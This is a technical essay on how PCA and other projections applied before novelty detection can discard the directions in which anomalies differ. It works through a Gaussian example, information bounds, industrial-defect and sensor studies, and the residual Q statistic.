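# Dimensionality Reduction Before Novelty Detection, and the Novelty It Discards

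## Novelty detection and what a projection removes

Novelty detection means learning from normal examples only, then flagging new observations that do not resemble them. Banks use it on card payments and factories use it on machine readings. Fraud and breakdowns are rare, varied and seldom labelled, so an ordinary two-class classifier would have almost no examples of them to learn from.

Each observation may consist of hundreds of measurements, and modelling normality in that many dimensions takes more data than most people have. Practitioners therefore often compress the observations before running the detector. Compression discards information, and some anomalies differ from normal data in exactly the information discarded. Which anomalies are affected depends on the compression method. The loss matters most where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, for instance in a system that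 should use a conservative concept (a simple rule that covers the approved examples and admits as little else as possible) to accept only outcomes resembling approved ones.

An anomaly here is a point that does not come from the process that produced the normal examples. Some writers distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) report in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Among cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the methods look for the same thing in every case: points in regions where normal data are improbable. Low probability is an imperfect proxy for coming from a different process. A dog that matched a typical cat on every measured feature would fall in the middle of the normal data, and no detector could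 pick it out from those features.

### Density as a score

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of normal data at a point $x$ with $d$ measurements. A density-based detector computes an estimate $\hat p$ from the normal examples and uses a decreasing function of it as the anomaly score, usually $s(x) = -\log \hat p(x)$. Detectors that use the distance to the nearest normal examples belong to the same family, since large distances mean that few normal points are nearby.

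Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Practitioners usually choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, say 1%, and set the threshold so that this share of normal examples scores above it. If the true density were known, the accepted region would be the smallest region, by volume, that holds at least $1-\alpha$ of the normal data. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the region, so the detector catches more anomalies but also rejects more normal points.

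The detector has no anomalies to learn from, so it needs some assumption about where they fall. Standard density methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole data space, as Ruff and colleagues point out. If they are, the detector misses the fewest anomalies by choosing the smallest region. This assumption usually goes unstated, and projection affects it in an unexpected way, described below.

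For classic density estimators that assume no particular shape, the sample needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension, as Ruff and colleagues note. A histogram with ten bins per axis has 10 cells in one dimension, 1,000 in three and $10^{100}$ in a hundred, where nearly all the cells stay empty whatever the sample. Kernel estimators, which place a small smooth bump on every example and sum the bumps, do better, but their mean squared error on a smooth density shrinks only like $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Halving that error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and $2^{26}$, or 67 million, times as much in a hundred. Neighbour distances also become less informative. The textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* describes how all pairs of points become almost equidistant, so that every point seems to lie in an almost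 equally sparse region.

### The pipeline

The common remedy first subtracts the mean $m$ of the normal examples from each point $x$, giving the centred point $u = x - m$. It then multiplies $u$ by a $k \times d$ matrix $P$, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, to get the projection $z = Pu$. Finally, it estimates the density $\hat q$ of the projected normal examples and flags $x$ whenever $-\log \hat q(z)$ exceeds a threshold chosen as before.

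It helps to write down what the second step does to a point. Take the rows of $P$ to be perpendicular and of unit length. (Changing coordinates in the small space brings any projection with $k$ independent rows into this form, and the same directions survive.) Every centred point then splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$u = P^\top P u + (I - P^\top P)u.$$

The first part lies in the retained subspace, and $z$ holds its coordinates. The second is the residual. Their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $u$. The length of the residual, or its square, is the reconstruction error. Some detectors use this error as a score, but the pipeline above discards it.

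Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most popular way to choose $P$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal data describes how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ of the $j$-th component is the variance along it. PCA keeps the $k$ components with the largest eigenvalues. No other $k$-dimensional subspace through the mean leaves a smaller average squared residual on the normal data.

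That optimality concerns only reconstruction. In a worked exercise on galaxy images, where a few components carry most of the variation, the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) stresses that PCA has no target and no prediction error, and that the variance of the dropped components equals the average squared reconstruction error. So "we kept 95% of the variance" describes how well the projection preserves normal points, not whether it preserves anomalies. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) criticizes PCA for keeping the dominant variance and dropping low-variance dimensions that may be the ones that distinguish anomalies.

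People still project data before looking for novelty, sometimes irreversibly. *EngineAD* (2026), a dataset of real vehicle-engine readings for testing anomaly detectors, was released only as eight principal components, the smallest number that explains 95% of the variance across the fleet. The projection also protects the company's proprietary data, since users cannot reconstruct the original readings. The accompanying paper states that the components preserve the patterns needed for effective anomaly detection. That may be true for the faults in that fleet, but the 95% rule gives no reason to think so.

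### A running example

One more quantity is needed before the example. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean, with each principal direction counted in its own standard deviations:

$$D^2(x) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{u_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $u_j$ is the coordinate of the centred point along component $j$. Using it as a score amounts to fitting a Gaussian to the normal data, because the negative log-density of a Gaussian is $D^2/2$ plus a constant.

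Suppose that normal data follow a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions whose principal components are the coordinate axes. The variance is 100 along 5 of the axes (a standard deviation of 10) and 0.01 along the other 95 (a standard deviation of 0.1). The 5 high-variance axes account for 99.8% of the total variance.

Anomaly A is the mean moved by 2 along one of the small axes, and anomaly B is the mean moved by 200 along one of the large axes. Each is 20 standard deviations from the mean along its axis, so each has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 400. For normal points the squared distance has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14, and only one normal point in a thousand exceeds 149. A detector that knows the true covariance and uses all 100 dimensions therefore catches both anomalies easily.

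A and B lie at very different ordinary distances from the mean. A typical normal point is about 22 units away, and B is nine times as far. A is only 2 units away, and only about one normal point in 100,000 is nearer. A is anomalous solely because it is displaced along a direction in which normal data barely vary. The example deliberately makes detection easier by using Gaussian data with a known covariance, so any problem detecting A or B after a projection is due to the projection.

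### What no later step can recover

Call $v$ a discarded direction if $Pv = 0$. The central fact about the pipeline takes two lines. For any point $x$ and any such $v$,

$$P(x + v - m) = P(x - m) + Pv = P(x - m),$$

and therefore $f(P(x+v-m)) = f(P(x-m))$ for every function $f$.

The second line applies to every detector built on the projected data, whether $f$ is a Gaussian fit, a nearest-neighbour distance or a large neural network. It holds for any length of $v$, so a point can move a million standard deviations along a discarded direction and keep its score. More normal examples improve the estimate $\hat q$, but they don't help it distinguish $x$ from $x+v$, because it receives the same input for both. The detector can distinguish them only if it is given something besides $Px$, such as the residual or a second projection.

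The region the detector accepts is as small as ever in the $k$ retained dimensions, but in the original space it extends without limit along every discarded direction, forming a sort of cylinder with infinite volume. With $d = 100$ and $k = 5$, the cylinder is unbounded in 95 dimensions. If anomalies were spread evenly over the original space, this would be a terrible region to accept, yet the detector would still look well calibrated because its false-alarm rate on normal data would be on target.

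Most anomalies will not line up exactly with a discarded direction. Their displacement generally has a retained part and a discarded part, and the detector can use only the retained part. A density on the five leading components misses A, while the reconstruction error outside those components misses B. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that points arbitrarily far from all normal data can have zero reconstruction error. A random projection almost surely keeps some trace of both A and B, though the trace may be faint.

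Projection can also hide an anomaly by mapping it to the same place as normal points. Suppose the normal data form a ring in the plane and an anomaly lies at the empty centre. Röchner and colleagues use this shape to make a simple detector fail, one that checks each feature separately for extreme values. After projection onto the horizontal axis, every detector fails, because the centre gets the same score as the ring points directly above and below it.

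*High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives a medical example. Many people in a dataset are about 20 years old, and a fair number have severe Alzheimer's disease, but a 20-year-old with severe Alzheimer's is extraordinary. If the data are projected onto age alone or severity alone, this patient is one of many with a similar value. Running a separate detector on each feature also misses the patient, because only the combination is unusual and neither projection contains it.

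The argument also holds for nonlinear encoders. If an encoder maps two inputs to the same code, a detector that scores only the code gives them the same score. Ruff and colleagues list "blind spots" caused by compression among the known problems with deep feature maps.

### A ceiling for partial losses

For anomalies that a projection weakens without erasing, there is a general bound. Write $F$ for the distribution of normal points and $G$ for the distribution of some kind of anomaly. A detector amounts to a region $R$ of points that it flags: $G(R)$ is its detection rate and $F(R)$ its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance between $F$ and $G$ is the largest gap that any region achieves,

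$$d_{TV}(F,G) = \sup_R \,\bigl( G(R) - F(R) \bigr),$$

so the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate never exceeds it.

Projection can only lower this ceiling. Flagging a region $R$ of the small space is the same as flagging all original points whose projections fall in $R$, and those points form one of the regions over which the supremum already runs. Hence, with $F_P$ and $G_P$ for the projected distributions,

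$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; d_{TV}(F_P, G_P) \;\le\; d_{TV}(F, G).$$

The right-hand inequality is the data-processing inequality. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states it for any function of the data, including randomized functions, so neither projecting the data nor rounding it or adding noise can raise the upper bound.

If a faulty process shifts Gaussian data by $\delta$ standard deviations along one axis, the total variation distance between the normal and faulty distributions is $2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A process that moves every normal point by 2 along A's axis has $\delta = 20$, and the distance is within $10^{-22}$ of 1, so near-perfect detection is possible. If the projection drops that axis, the distance is exactly 0, and every test on the remaining data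 has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. If the projection instead left a shift of one standard deviation, the distance would be 0.38.

Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, a single-author preprint, considers classifiers that have labelled examples of the rare class. If the label depends only on discarded components, and all components are statistically independent, the PCA projection carries no information about the label. The best classifier on the projected data then gives every point the same answer, despite the labelled examples and even with more than 99.9999% of the variance retained. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. PCA guarantees only uncorrelated components, which are independent for Gaussian data but often dependent otherwise, and a dependence between retained and discarded components could leave usable information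 about the label. Tembine calls the configuration an absolute worst case, which seems fair.

At the low false-alarm rates that people want in practice, the total variation bound is well above the detection rate that any test can achieve. For the leftover shift of one standard deviation and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bound allows a detection rate of 39%, but the best possible test reaches about 9%. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) finds the same kind of gap for tests of whether a given record was in a model's training data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the total variation bound allowed a detection rate of 10.1%, while the optimal test on the pair of distributions used in the analysis reached 0.22% to 0.24%.

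The same paper gives a tighter bound, $\alpha + \sqrt{c\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, where $c$ is the variance, under the normal distribution, of the ratio of the two densities. This bound was about 0.9% in the privacy setting and is 14% for the one-standard-deviation shift. Projection cannot increase $c$ either. A seemingly modest loss of total variation can therefore remove most of a detector's useful power when false alarms must be rare.

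### Why project at all

Projection can only lower the ceiling, but it can still help a novelty detector. The ceiling is set by the best test for a known $F$ and a known $G$, whereas a detector has only $n$ normal examples to work from. When $n$ is small, the detector performs far below the ceiling, and a projection can reduce that gap even though it lowers the ceiling.

The covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples has rank at most $n-1$. In the running example, which has 100 dimensions, it therefore has no inverse when $n$ is 100 or less, and the Mahalanobis distance does not exist. With 110 examples, the distance exists but is misleading. The training examples have an average squared distance of 99, and none can exceed about 108, while a fresh normal point averages about 1,375. A threshold set on the training scores would flag practically every new normal point. Setting it on held-out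 normal examples fixes the false alarms, but requires still more data and leaves the inverse covariance as noisy as before. Using only the five large axes nearly eliminates this problem. A fresh normal point then averages 5.3, compared with 5 under the true covariance.

A second benefit remains even when the covariance is known exactly. Suppose an anomaly is milder than B, with the mean moved by 4 standard deviations along one large axis and ordinary random variation on all the others. In 100 dimensions, the move adds 16 to a squared distance that already has a standard deviation of about 14 among normal points, so the anomaly hardly stands out. In the five large dimensions, the squared distance of normal points averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so an extra 16 is easy to see. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* describes the same dilution in aircraft inspection, where slight noise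 in thousands of normal airframe test results obscures the few results that reveal the fault.

Both benefits depend on the anomaly lying in the dimensions that are kept. According to the chapter, leaving out relevant dimensions can do far more harm than including irrelevant ones, especially when few dimensions matter, and different anomalies may need different dimensions. For example, when the covariance is known, keeping the 95 small axes barely affects the detection of B, which still scores 400 against a normal average of 100. Dropping those axes makes the detector miss A entirely.

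## Density estimation on leading principal components

When PCA supplies the projection, the analyst computes the eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ of the covariance matrix of the normal examples and sorts them so that $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. The number of components to keep usually follows from a threshold $\rho$, often 95% or 99%:

$$k = \min\Bigl\{\, m : \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d} \ge \rho \Bigr\}.$$

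The explained-variance rule keeps the smallest number $k$ of leading principal components that together hold at least a share $\rho$ of the total variance. The density estimator then uses only the $k$ coordinates $z_j = v_j^\top u$ of each centred point $u$, where $v_j$ is the direction of the $j$-th component.

The simplest estimator is a Gaussian. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, so the Gaussian score is just the Mahalanobis sum cut off after $k$ terms:

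$$D_k^2(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A kernel estimator places a bump on each projected example, and a nearest-neighbour score measures how far $z$ lies from the closest one. The first few components dominate the distances in both methods unless the analyst whitens the coordinates. Both methods work much better in the smaller space. Halving the error of a kernel estimate takes about 4.8 times as much data in five dimensions, but about 67 million times as much in a hundred.

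### The scores of A and B

The total variance in the running example is 500.95. Four of the large axes hold 79.8% of it and all five hold 99.8%, so every threshold from 80% to 99.8% gives $k = 5$.

Anomaly B keeps its whole displacement. Its coordinates are 200 on one axis and zero on the other four, so $D_5^2 = 400$, compared with an average of 5 for normal points. All three estimators flag it.

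Anomaly A differs from the mean only along a low-variance axis, which the projection drops. Its five projected coordinates are therefore all zero, and $D_5^2 = 0$. The Gaussian density peaks at this point, so no normal example can score as more normal than A. The AUROC for A against normal points is 0%, which is worse than guessing. Kernel and nearest-neighbour scores give almost the same result, because the projected normal examples are densest around the mean.

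The 0% result applies only to a single point that lies at the mean on every axis except A's. The faulty process described earlier, which moves every normal point by 2 along A's axis, gives an AUROC of exactly 50%.

Raising the threshold to 99.9% lets the detector catch A. The rule then keeps 45 of the 95 small axes, for a total of $k = 50$. Because the small axes all have the same variance, sampling noise determines which 45 directions among them are kept. On average, these preserve 45/95 of A's squared displacement, or about 190 of the original 400, which is well above the normal average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst who had only normal data would have no reason to prefer 99.9% to 99.8%, or the reverse.

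Many analysts first divide each measurement by its standard deviation. This also helps in the running example, because all the eigenvalues become 1 and the 95% rule keeps 95 components. But it works only because each low-variance direction there is a single measurement. Suppose two thermometers in the same tank have readings with a correlation of 0.99. After scaling, the first component is the average of the two and holds 99.5% of the variance, while the second is their difference and holds 0.5%. If one thermometer reads one standard deviation high and the other reads one standard deviation low, each reading alone is ordinary, but the difference is 14 standard deviations from its mean. The 99% rule discards this difference, which would reveal a broken thermometer.

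### Why normal variance does not locate anomalies

The eigenvalues come from normal examples alone, and an anomaly by definition comes from another process. The amount that normal readings vary along a direction therefore doesn't limit how far a fault will push them along it. A fault might exaggerate ordinary variation, as when a pump whose speed normally varies runs far too fast. It might equally break a relation that always held before, such as the agreement between the two thermometers.

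A shift of length $\delta$ along component $j$ adds $\delta^2/\lambda_j$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the same shift stands out most where normal data vary least. In the running example, an anomaly at distance 2 from the mean in a random direction has an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of 380, of which the five leading axes contribute 0.002. If anomalies are equally likely to move in any direction, the explained-variance rule discards the most useful components first.

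Anomalies need not be spread evenly across the components. Whether real anomalies are concentrated in the leading or the trailing components is an empirical question, and the answer differs between datasets.

### Industrial defects and negated PCA

The clearest evidence for the trailing components comes from *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020). Rippel et al. used MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of industrial objects and textures in 15 categories, whose training images show no defects. They passed each image through EfficientNet-B4, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and took its internal features at nine successive levels, averaged over positions in the image. For each category they fitted a Gaussian to the features of normal images and scored test images by Mahalanobis distance. To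 keep the covariance matrix invertible, they used shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix.

They then repeated the test after ordinary PCA and after what they call negated PCA, which keeps the components with the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest.

| Components kept | AUROC, level 7 | AUROC, scores summed over levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 94.8% |
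| Leading, 99% of variance | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Leading, 95% of variance | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Trailing, last 1% of variance | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Trailing, last 0.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Trailing, last 0.01% | 89.6% | 94.0% |

Level 7 gave the best uncompressed result, with the detector ranking 3.3% of anomaly–normal pairs in the wrong order. Dropping the last 1% of the variance doubled that share to 6.6%, and dropping the last 5% raised it to 12.9%. Keeping only the last 1% worked almost as well as keeping everything. Even the last 0.01%, about 16 features out of 272, did better than the components that held 95%.

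The scores vary a good deal between categories, which the averages don't show. The standard errors at level 7 are 1.0 points for the uncompressed detector and 2.1 for the 99% version, so that comparison alone isn't decisive. However, the 99% rule lowered the AUROC at all nine levels, and the 95% rule lowered it further at each. The small advantage of negated PCA in the summed scores, 95.6% against 94.8%, is well within the errors. The experiment supports the conclusion that the trailing components were sufficient and, less firmly, that they were better than the full set.

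At level 7, plain distance from the mean reached 82.9%. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised this to 85.1%. The full Mahalanobis distance reached 96.7%, so most of the gain came from accounting for correlations between features. As with the thermometers, the informative low-variance directions were largely combinations of features, and scaling each feature separately did not reveal them.

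Rippel and colleagues reported at the time that their summed score was about ten points above the best earlier result on MVTec AD that used no labelled defects. They suggest that features which barely vary among normal images are hard to learn from normal images alone, so a network trained on more varied pictures has an advantage. (Such a network may have lost information of its own before PCA begins.)

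### Fewer false alarms, fewer detections

Ordinary PCA had one apparent benefit in these tests. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions, so that distribution gives the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate without held-out data. Rippel and colleagues tried this on level 7 of EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network. With all features and a target false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector flagged 99.8% of normal test images, the same overfitting as in the earlier case of 110 examples in 100 dimensions. They had to add altered copies of the images to the training set to get usable thresholds.

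The table gives the false-alarm rate they then measured, followed by the detection rate.

| Target false-alarm rate | Leading 99% | All features | Trailing components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 17.9% / 77.8% | 30.4% / 89.1% | 47.4% / 94.0% |
| 4.6% | 10.1% / 71.2% | 19.3% / 84.2% | 29.8% / 88.9% |
| 0.3% | 5.8% / 66.1% | 13.5% / 80.2% | 18.9% / 83.2% |
| 0.006% | 1.9% / 61.3% | 9.3% / 76.3% | 11.3% / 78.5% |
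| 0.00006% | 0.7% / 57.0% | 6.5% / 72.7% | 6.8% / 74.4% |

(The paper's table labels the trailing components as the last 1% of the variance, while its text gives 0.01%.)

In every row, PCA lowers both false alarms and detections. Part of this is better calibration, because a few examples are enough to estimate large eigenvalues fairly well, whereas errors in the small ones inflate the scores of new normal images. But raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, so it is more useful to compare cells with similar false-alarm rates. At false-alarm rates of roughly 6% to 7%, the leading components caught 66.1% of defects, all features 72.7% and the trailing components 74.4%. Near 10%, the figures were 71.2%, 76.3% and 78.5%. The rates are only approximately matched because they are averages over categories, but PCA seems to have lowered detection by at least five percentage points.

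None of the three versions came close to its target false-alarm rate when that target was low. The gap was larger with EfficientNet-B4, where the version using all features had a target of 0.3% but raised false alarms on 44.7% of normal images. To use the low-variance directions, an analyst needs enough normal examples to estimate their variance.

### The erasure theorem

In the image tests, the leading components still caught most defects. Tembine's information-erasure theorem covers the worst case mentioned earlier, in which they would flag defects no more often than normal points. In that case, a point's class depends only on the discarded coordinates, and all the coordinates are independent.

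The retained coordinates are independent of the discarded ones by assumption, and therefore of anything computed from the discarded ones, including the class. The proof does not use variance, so it holds even if the explained variance is arbitrarily close to 100%. It would also hold if the analyst had kept the trailing coordinates and the class had depended on the leading ones.

A second theorem gives the cost of the constant answer that is then the best available. If $C_{ab}$ is the cost of answering $a$ when the truth is $b$, and $\pi_b$ is the frequency of class $b$, the expected cost is

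$$\min_a \sum_b C_{ab}\,\pi_b.$$

If one point in a thousand belongs to the rare class and both kinds of error are weighted equally, that answer is "normal", which is right 99.9% of the time but detects none of the rare points.

The conclusion can fail when the retained and discarded coordinates are dependent. Suppose the retained coordinate $z_1$ is Gaussian with variance 100, and the discarded coordinate is $z_2 = 0.0007\,(z_1^2 - 100)$. The two are uncorrelated, and $z_2$ has a variance of about 0.01, so PCA drops it. Suppose also that a point is rare when $z_2$ exceeds 0.56. This happens exactly when $z_1$ is above 30 or below −30, so a detector that uses $z_1$ alone can find every rare point. Although the class is defined by the discarded coordinate alone, the projection loses nothing because $z_1$ determines $z_2$. The theorem therefore proves that complete erasure is possible, but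 does not establish how often real data come near it.

Tembine also proposes two remedies. The first gives labelled rare examples extra weight in the covariance matrix, but a novelty detector has no such examples. The second, expectile PCA, needs no labels. It gives extra weight to training points with large residuals because rare events are expected to be among them, but there are none if the training data are all normal.

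The preprint claims that as this weighting becomes extreme, expectile PCA always retains some information about the rare class. This claim is too strong. The proof shows only that the reweighted variance along the discarded coordinates is positive, but those coordinates enter the projection only if that variance exceeds the variance of the leading ones. For example, suppose one coordinate is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an independent one between −0.1 and 0.1. In the extreme limit the method minimizes the largest residual, so it keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, as ordinary PCA does.

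### Outliers in sensor readings

Onderwater (2013), in *Outlier Preservation by Dimensionality Reduction Techniques*, tested more directly whether points that are outliers before the reduction are still outliers afterwards. The data were 500 sets of readings from each of three networks: six light sensors in New York offices, seven Wi-Fi signal monitors in a library and five sound-level meters in a kindergarten. Onderwater scaled every sensor to unit variance and identified outliers by peeling, which draws the smallest convex shape around the data, removes the point on its surface with the largest total distance to the others, and repeats until a removal hardly shrinks the shape. He then reduced the data to two dimensions and peeled again.

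He compared PCA with two other reduction methods. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges points in the smaller space so that their distances match the original ones, and t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours close. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of original outliers that are still outliers after reduction with the share of outliers after reduction that were outliers before. PCA scored 0.33 on light, 0 on signal strength and 0.35 on sound. MDS scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.89, and t-SNE scored 0 on all three.

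These scores and the correlation coefficients that Onderwater also reports imply that the three datasets had only 5, 9 and 10 original outliers. PCA preserved 2, 0 and 3 of them, or 5 of 24 in total, and MDS preserved 20. Several of the outliers that PCA lost landed in the interior of its plot, as A does in the running example.

The test's design complicates the contrast with MDS. Classical MDS with Euclidean distances is equivalent to PCA, as the paper notes, but the version tested used Mahalanobis distances between the original points. This in effect whitens the data, giving low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. Peeling also used Mahalanobis distances to choose outliers, so the test favoured a method built on the same distances. Whitening cannot be the whole explanation, since t-SNE also used it and preserved nothing. MDS also penalizes errors in squared distances,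 so distant points strongly influence the arrangement.

MDS in this form is also poorly suited to novelty detection, because it arranges a fixed set of points, outliers included, and provides no map for a new observation. The test measures only whether a reduction preserves the points that peeling picks out in the original space, and these may not be real anomalies such as a burglary or a broken sensor. The PCA result is still informative, because reducing everyday data from only five to seven dimensions to two components lost most of the points that had stood out.

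### When the discarded directions carry noise

The case for dropping low-variance components is that they may hold mostly irrelevant variation. Some of the best support comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). Out-of-distribution detection is closely related to novelty detection, and its goal is to flag inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. In this study, the classifiers were trained on small photographs of objects, and the out-of-distribution inputs came from other datasets, including house numbers, scenes and patches of texture.

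They applied PCA to the features in the last layer before the classifier's output. Their "global" filter sets $k$ by a variance threshold, zeroes every point's residual and passes the filtered features to an existing detector. A Mahalanobis score on these features therefore uses only the leading components. They measured performance by AUGRC, which summarizes the errors that remain as the system abstains on more and more of its least confident inputs. Lower AUGRC is better, and its values aren't comparable with AUROC values.

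On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, filtering improved the Mahalanobis score by an average of 24.1 points. It helped in 50 comparisons and hurt in 14, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On a vision transformer pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned, the same filter worsened the score by an average of 3.56 points. It helped in 9 comparisons and hurt in 23, though with $p = 0.098$ the evidence of harm is weak.

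Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse. As a classifier trains, the features of each class can contract towards the class mean, while the means move apart into a symmetric arrangement. The VGG-13 features had collapsed much further than the transformer's. When collapse is strong, the leading components largely describe differences between classes, and the remaining components mostly describe scatter within classes. Outsiders may share some of that scatter with the training images, such as texture or colour, and removing it makes the two easier to tell apart. The paper presents this mechanism as exploratory, but it found that filtering barely changed the collapse measurements of the training data, so the benefit cannot have come from tighter classes.

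The global filter improved the Mahalanobis score on VGG-13 by 24.1 points, but it improved three other detectors that rely on angles, class boundaries or neighbours by only 0.16 to 0.34 points. When the ranking was rerun with filtered versions, the Mahalanobis score on VGG-13 still did not join any group of leading detectors. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length, which discards no direction, also beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons. On the transformer, scores based on the residual, which density estimation on the leading components discards, were among the leaders for outsiders at every distance from the training data.

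### What decides between the two cases

The leading components capture different things in the two image studies. In a collapsed classifier, training on labels has concentrated the differences between classes in the high-variance directions, and the novel images are of different kinds from the training images. With defect-free photographs of a single product, no labels have shaped the components this way, so the leading ones capture ordinary variation among good items, which a scratch need not resemble.

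For Gaussian data the trade-off has a simple form. Let a faulty process shift component $j$ by $a_j$ standard deviations. Write $S$ for the sum of $a_j^2$ over the $k$ leading components and $s$ for the sum over the rest. The squared distance on the leading components rises by $S$, and its standard deviation among normal points is $\sqrt{2k}$. With all $d$ components it rises by $S+s$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. By this measure of separation, discarding the trailing components helps when

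$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{2k}} > \frac{S+s}{\sqrt{2d}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s < S\left(\sqrt{d/k} - 1\right).$$

In the running example the bracket is 3.47. Discarding can only hurt detection of a shift along A's axis, where $S = 0$, but it helps with a shift along B's axis, where $s = 0$. For a fault that touches every axis, PCA helps only if the average $a_j^2$ is at least about 5.5 times as large on a leading axis as on a trailing one. In original units, the fault would have to move points about 234 times as far along each leading axis as along each trailing one.

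This calculation assumes that the covariance is known. With few normal examples the small eigenvalues are unreliable, as the false alarms on MVTec AD showed, which favours dropping or shrinking the trailing components even when $s$ is somewhat above the limit. More normal data solves this problem, but the analyst still needs to compare $S$ with $s$. The eigenvalues give the standard deviations in which $a_j$ is measured, but the shifts themselves have to come from a few recorded faults, faults introduced on purpose, or an engineer's knowledge of how the machine fails. Even a handful of past anomalies would let the analyst make the comparison before choosing $k$.

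## Reconstruction error and the novelty it misses

An analyst who has fitted the principal components doesn't have to throw the residual away. Its squared length can itself be the anomaly score. Normal points lie close to the retained subspace, so a point far from it has probably broken some relation that the normal data obey. Because the components are perpendicular, the score is the sum of squares of the discarded coordinates:

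$$Q(x) = \lVert u - P^\top P u \rVert^2 = \sum_{j>k} z_j^2.$$

Engineers who monitor industrial processes call this the Q statistic or the squared prediction error. (An autoencoder's reconstruction error is its nonlinear counterpart.)

### Setting the threshold

For Gaussian data, each $z_j^2$ has mean $\lambda_j$ and variance $2\lambda_j^2$. The mean of $Q$ is therefore the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and its variance is twice the sum of their squares. The exact distribution is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which is awkward to work with. Jackson and Mudholkar published the usual shortcut in 1979. Write $\theta_i = \sum_{j>k} \lambda_j^i$ for the sums of powers of the discarded eigenvalues, and $c_\alpha$ for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The threshold for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is approximately

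$$Q_\alpha = \theta_1\left[1 + \frac{c_\alpha h_0\sqrt{2\theta_2}}{\theta_1} + \frac{\theta_2 h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0}, \qquad h_0 = 1 - \frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}.$$

The formula works because $Q$ raised to the power $h_0$ is close to normally distributed. The analyst needs only the discarded eigenvalues, which PCA has already computed.

In the running example, PCA discards 95 axes with variance 0.01 each. Normal points have an average $Q$ of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The power $h_0$ is 1/3, and the threshold for 1% false alarms is 1.30. Anomaly A lies 2 units from the mean along one of the discarded axes. It had the most normal score possible on the leading components, but its $Q$ is 4, which makes it easy to catch.

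The residual score also works well with small samples because it never divides by a small eigenvalue. With only 30 normal examples, the full Mahalanobis distance doesn't exist, but $Q$ still works tolerably. $Q$ averages about 0.76 on training examples and about 1.20 on new normal points, because the subspace fits random variation in the sample. A threshold computed from the estimated eigenvalues would flag far more than 1% of new normal points, so the threshold is better set on held-out examples. A scores about 4 either way.

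### Why B looks perfectly normal

PCA retains the large axis along which anomaly B is displaced, so B's residual is zero and no normal point can score lower. The AUROC for B is 0%, the same as for A when the detector used only the leading components. If a faulty process instead shifted every normal point by 200 along this axis, the residuals would not change and the AUROC would be 50%.

$Q$ accepts any point close enough to the retained subspace, so the region it accepts is narrow in the 95 discarded dimensions but unbounded in the five retained ones. $Q$ detects a pump whose speed and power consumption no longer match, but it misses a pump whose speed rises by twenty times its normal variation if every related reading rises in proportion.

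Estimation error can hide this weakness in a small trial. With 30 examples, the fitted subspace tilts slightly. Over a distance of 200 units, this tilt gives B a squared residual of about 17 on average, so the detector catches B by accident. With 1,000 examples the tilt is smaller, B's residual falls to about 0.4, and the detector misses B. The switch happens at roughly 300 examples, so in this case collecting more normal data makes the detector worse.

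### Combining the two scores

The obvious remedy is to score both parts of the point. Process engineers pair $Q$ with Hotelling's $T^2$, their name for the squared Mahalanobis distance $D_k^2$ on the retained components, and flag a point if either score exceeds its threshold. For a total false-alarm rate of 1% in the running example, each score can have a rate of 0.5%, which gives thresholds of 16.7 for $T^2$ and 1.34 for $Q$. The accepted region is then bounded in every direction. The scores also give some hint about the fault. A high $T^2$ means that familiar variation is unusually large, and a high $Q$ means that measurements which normally move together no longer do.

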